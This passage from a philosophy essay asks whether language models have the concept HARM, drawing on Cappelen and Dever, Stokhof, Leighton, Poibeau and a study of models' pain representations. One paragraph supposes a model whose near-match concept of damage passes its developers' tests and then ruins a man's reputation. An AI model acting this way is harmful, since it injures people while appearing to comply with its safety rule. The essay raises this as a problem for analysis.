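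Leighton doesn't conclude that the debate is merely verbal, because each theory helps explain something. Grice's, for example, explains hints and lies well. But Leighton objects to using its requirements to decide who counts as a language user. A two-year-old who points at a cookie and says "want" communicates well without Grice's nested intentions. Leighton recommends asking in what sense models take part in language, and for what purposes that sense matters.

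This is good advice for HARM, but Leighton's starting point is less neutral than he suggests. He says most parties agree that models have no mental states, though some philosophers deny this. He also says that a system takes part in language if it can take up what others say, repair misunderstandings and adjust when corrected. This criterion is close to one of the disputed theories, which explains meaning by social practice.

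Stokhof (2025), in *On Travelling Concepts*, gives a different reason not to expect a single verdict. He thinks many concepts travel. They change a little to suit each practice but keep enough in common to count as the same concept. We explain why a friend is angry, why an experiment failed and how to solve an equation, and no single use is the real concept of explanation. HARM seems to travel too. A doctor weighs a drug's harms against its benefits, whereas a court may ask whether a harm is the kind that entitles someone to compensation.

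Stokhof's view allows that some uses of a concept are better than others, because a practice has a purpose and the world limits which practices can serve it. A doctor who counted every injection as a reason not to treat anyone would be misusing HARM, because the concept's purpose in medicine is to help people choose treatments. We can also say how well someone understands something for a certain purpose, for example, that a pupil understands calculus well for a fourteen-year-old. Similarly, the hospital's model might grasp HARM well enough to sort reports but not to advise on doses.

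Stokhof applies this to UNDERSTANDING. He argues that people's understanding of language is tied to what they do with their bodies, so calling what a chatbot does "understanding language" splits the concept in two. Whether the two become one again depends partly on whether we come to accept such systems in our practices, but not only on that. Even if people decided to say that the hospital's model has HARM, it would still mark appendix operations as harm and miss slander.

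### Full minds and alien concepts

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, start with the ordinary observation that ChatGPT understands questions and answers them. They think it is a mistake to start with a theory of meaning instead. They argue that if ChatGPT reliably gives correct answers, it knows things, and if it knows things, it believes them. Answering is also an action, and actions involve intentions, which involve goals. They conclude that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent. By the same reasoning, a model that reliably tells a nurse which of two doses would harm a patient knows which one would, and so must have the concept HARM.

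Cappelen and Dever don't think strange mistakes count for much against this. Children invent facts and walk away mid-conversation, and nobody doubts that they have minds. That is a fair reply to someone who cites a single silly answer. But the argument also relies on links between abilities that we know mostly from people, and some of these links are weaker in models. GPT-4o could explain a rhyme scheme and judge a bad rhyme correctly, but it couldn't use either ability when writing. Cappelen and Dever say only strong evidence should persuade us that a link has failed, and we seem to have such evidence for some concepts in some models.

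Sambrotta would also reject the starting point, since he thinks a model only conforms to the patterns of people who answer questions. Cappelen and Dever reply that they are far more confident that ChatGPT understands a question about the capital of France than they are of any philosophical argument, including their own, and many users would agree. But someone can be sure that a model answers questions, in the everyday sense, without being sure that it stands by its answers.

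Cappelen and Dever also think that an AI system could have concepts that people lack. They imagine one that searches medical records, weather reports and much else to find out why people in some town are dying younger. It identifies a factor shared by certain hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent spell of high pressure, and no human word fits it. They also mention a neuron in the language model GPT-2 XL that another model tentatively linked to "truth, skin, or sun". The neuron might reflect a mixture of three familiar concepts, or a concept that people don't have.

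Donald Davidson argued that we could have no reason to call something a language if we could translate none of it. *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme* uses his argument to deny that language models create separate worlds. Cappelen and Dever answer that we might recognise a system's behaviour as intelligent sorting and still find that none of our categories match its own. Davidson's argument is in any case more effective against a wholly alien set of concepts than against a few alien ones. If we understood most of what the system in the town reported, we could recognise that one of its words had no equivalent in our language.

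A concept that nearly matches ours could be more dangerous than one nobody recognises. Cappelen and Dever discuss Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. We can give a system that law only if it has our concept of harm, or one close enough. A model with DAMAGE instead would obey the law in most of the cases its developers thought to test, but might then ruin a man's reputation without breaking its version of the law. So whether the model shares our concept is a substantive question rather than a verbal one.

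### Holding a model to what it says

Suppose the nurse asks a model whether a dose will harm her patient, and it answers no. If a colleague had given that answer, the nurse could ask for her reasons, expect her to speak up if she later learnt otherwise, and blame her if she had been careless. Poibeau, in *Factuality Beyond Reference in LLMs*, points out that a model can refer to things successfully and still produce false or unstable statements about them. It might answer no in the morning and yes in the afternoon, even though "harm" refers to the same thing both times. He therefore shifts his focus from reference to commitment and accountability.

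According to Leighton, current models don't own what they say or bear any consequences for it. They also don't acknowledge errors or defend claims as their own. He doesn't think saved notes change this, because finding an old statement is different from being bound by it. A model might conclude in one conversation that an action is right and in another that it is wrong, and show no sign of needing to reconcile the two.

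Leighton calls this a difference in kind that better training will not fix. But he limits his argument to current systems, and much of what he asks for can be tested. A model could look up its earlier verdict on the dose, identify it as its own, detect the conflict, and either defend the verdict or warn the nurse. If it did this reliably and without prompting, Leighton would have to say what more ownership requires. It is harder to see what would count as a model bearing the consequences.

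In the meantime, he recommends that people in high-stakes settings treat a model's output as a suggestion to check, and that developers, deployers and users remain responsible. The nurse should follow this advice even if the model tracks harm, can reason about it and shares our concept. Telling her that the model "has the concept of harm" may be accurate, but it could mislead her into relying on the model as she would on a colleague.

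### Sapience and sentience

People may also take "The model has the concept HARM" to imply that the model can feel. These are separate claims under Brandom's distinction between sentience (animal awareness) and sapience (the grasp of concepts), which Simonelli applies to language models. A parrot that says "red" in response to red things is sentient but not sapient. A colour sensor is neither, although Brandom allows that artefacts can also respond reliably to red things.

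If the distinction is sound, a model could have the concept HARM without feeling anything. A dog can suffer from a kick even if Brandom is right that it has no concepts. Conversely, a woman born unable to feel pain can still have the concept PAIN and know not to step on someone's foot.

Cappelen and Dever leave consciousness out of their argument because they think it is too hard a subject, it may not be a single thing, and we can study belief and planning without it. Millière and Buckner report that most philosophers and cognitive scientists who discuss the question think current language models are unlikely to be conscious. Some hold that consciousness depends on a living body. Others say the standard design lacks features that leading theories require, such as feedback loops and a "global workspace" that shares information between specialised systems. None of these reasons is about how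 well a model understands harm. In one survey, though, 67 per cent of American adults attributed some degree of consciousness to ChatGPT, and more frequent users were more inclined to do so.

A model's grasp of the concept PAIN makes its reports of pain weaker evidence that it feels pain. A dog's yelp is good evidence partly because the dog didn't learn to yelp from descriptions of pain. A model has learnt from a vast number of such descriptions, so it could write a convincing one whether or not it felt anything.

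*The Pain Axis* (2026) therefore examines models' internal states and choices. It treats pain as a state that is typically aversive, disrupts reasoning and leads to attempts to end it. The researchers looked for a direction in models' activity that represents pain. They compared how active this direction was in conversations where someone directed harm at the model, where the model saw a user suffering, and where neither happened. In another task, modelled on research into whether animals give themselves painkillers, they steered the models' activity and had the models choose between two buttons. The buttons' stated consequences ranged from no effect to harm to the user, another model or the model itself. They conclude that models represent harm directed at themselves and act on it.

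Someone can represent harm to herself without suffering it. A patient who wrongly believes her medicine is poison represents harm to herself and refuses the medicine on that basis. If a state in a model played the whole role that pain plays in people, a functionalist would say the model was in pain, but showing that a state plays that role would take much more than a few choices between buttons. *The Pain Axis* leaves open whether such states could be conscious and whether moral standing requires consciousness.

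Cappelen and Dever set consciousness aside and argue that things can go better or worse for a model because it has goals. They compare the model to a dead person whose life's work later succeeds or fails. They add that this wellbeing might count for so little that almost no benefit to the model could justify even moderate harm to a person. Concepts matter to this argument only indirectly, because a thinker can't have the goal of avoiding harm as such without having the concept HARM. But moral standing doesn't depend on having that goal, since people can harm a newborn baby, who has no concept of harm and isn't answerable to anyone.
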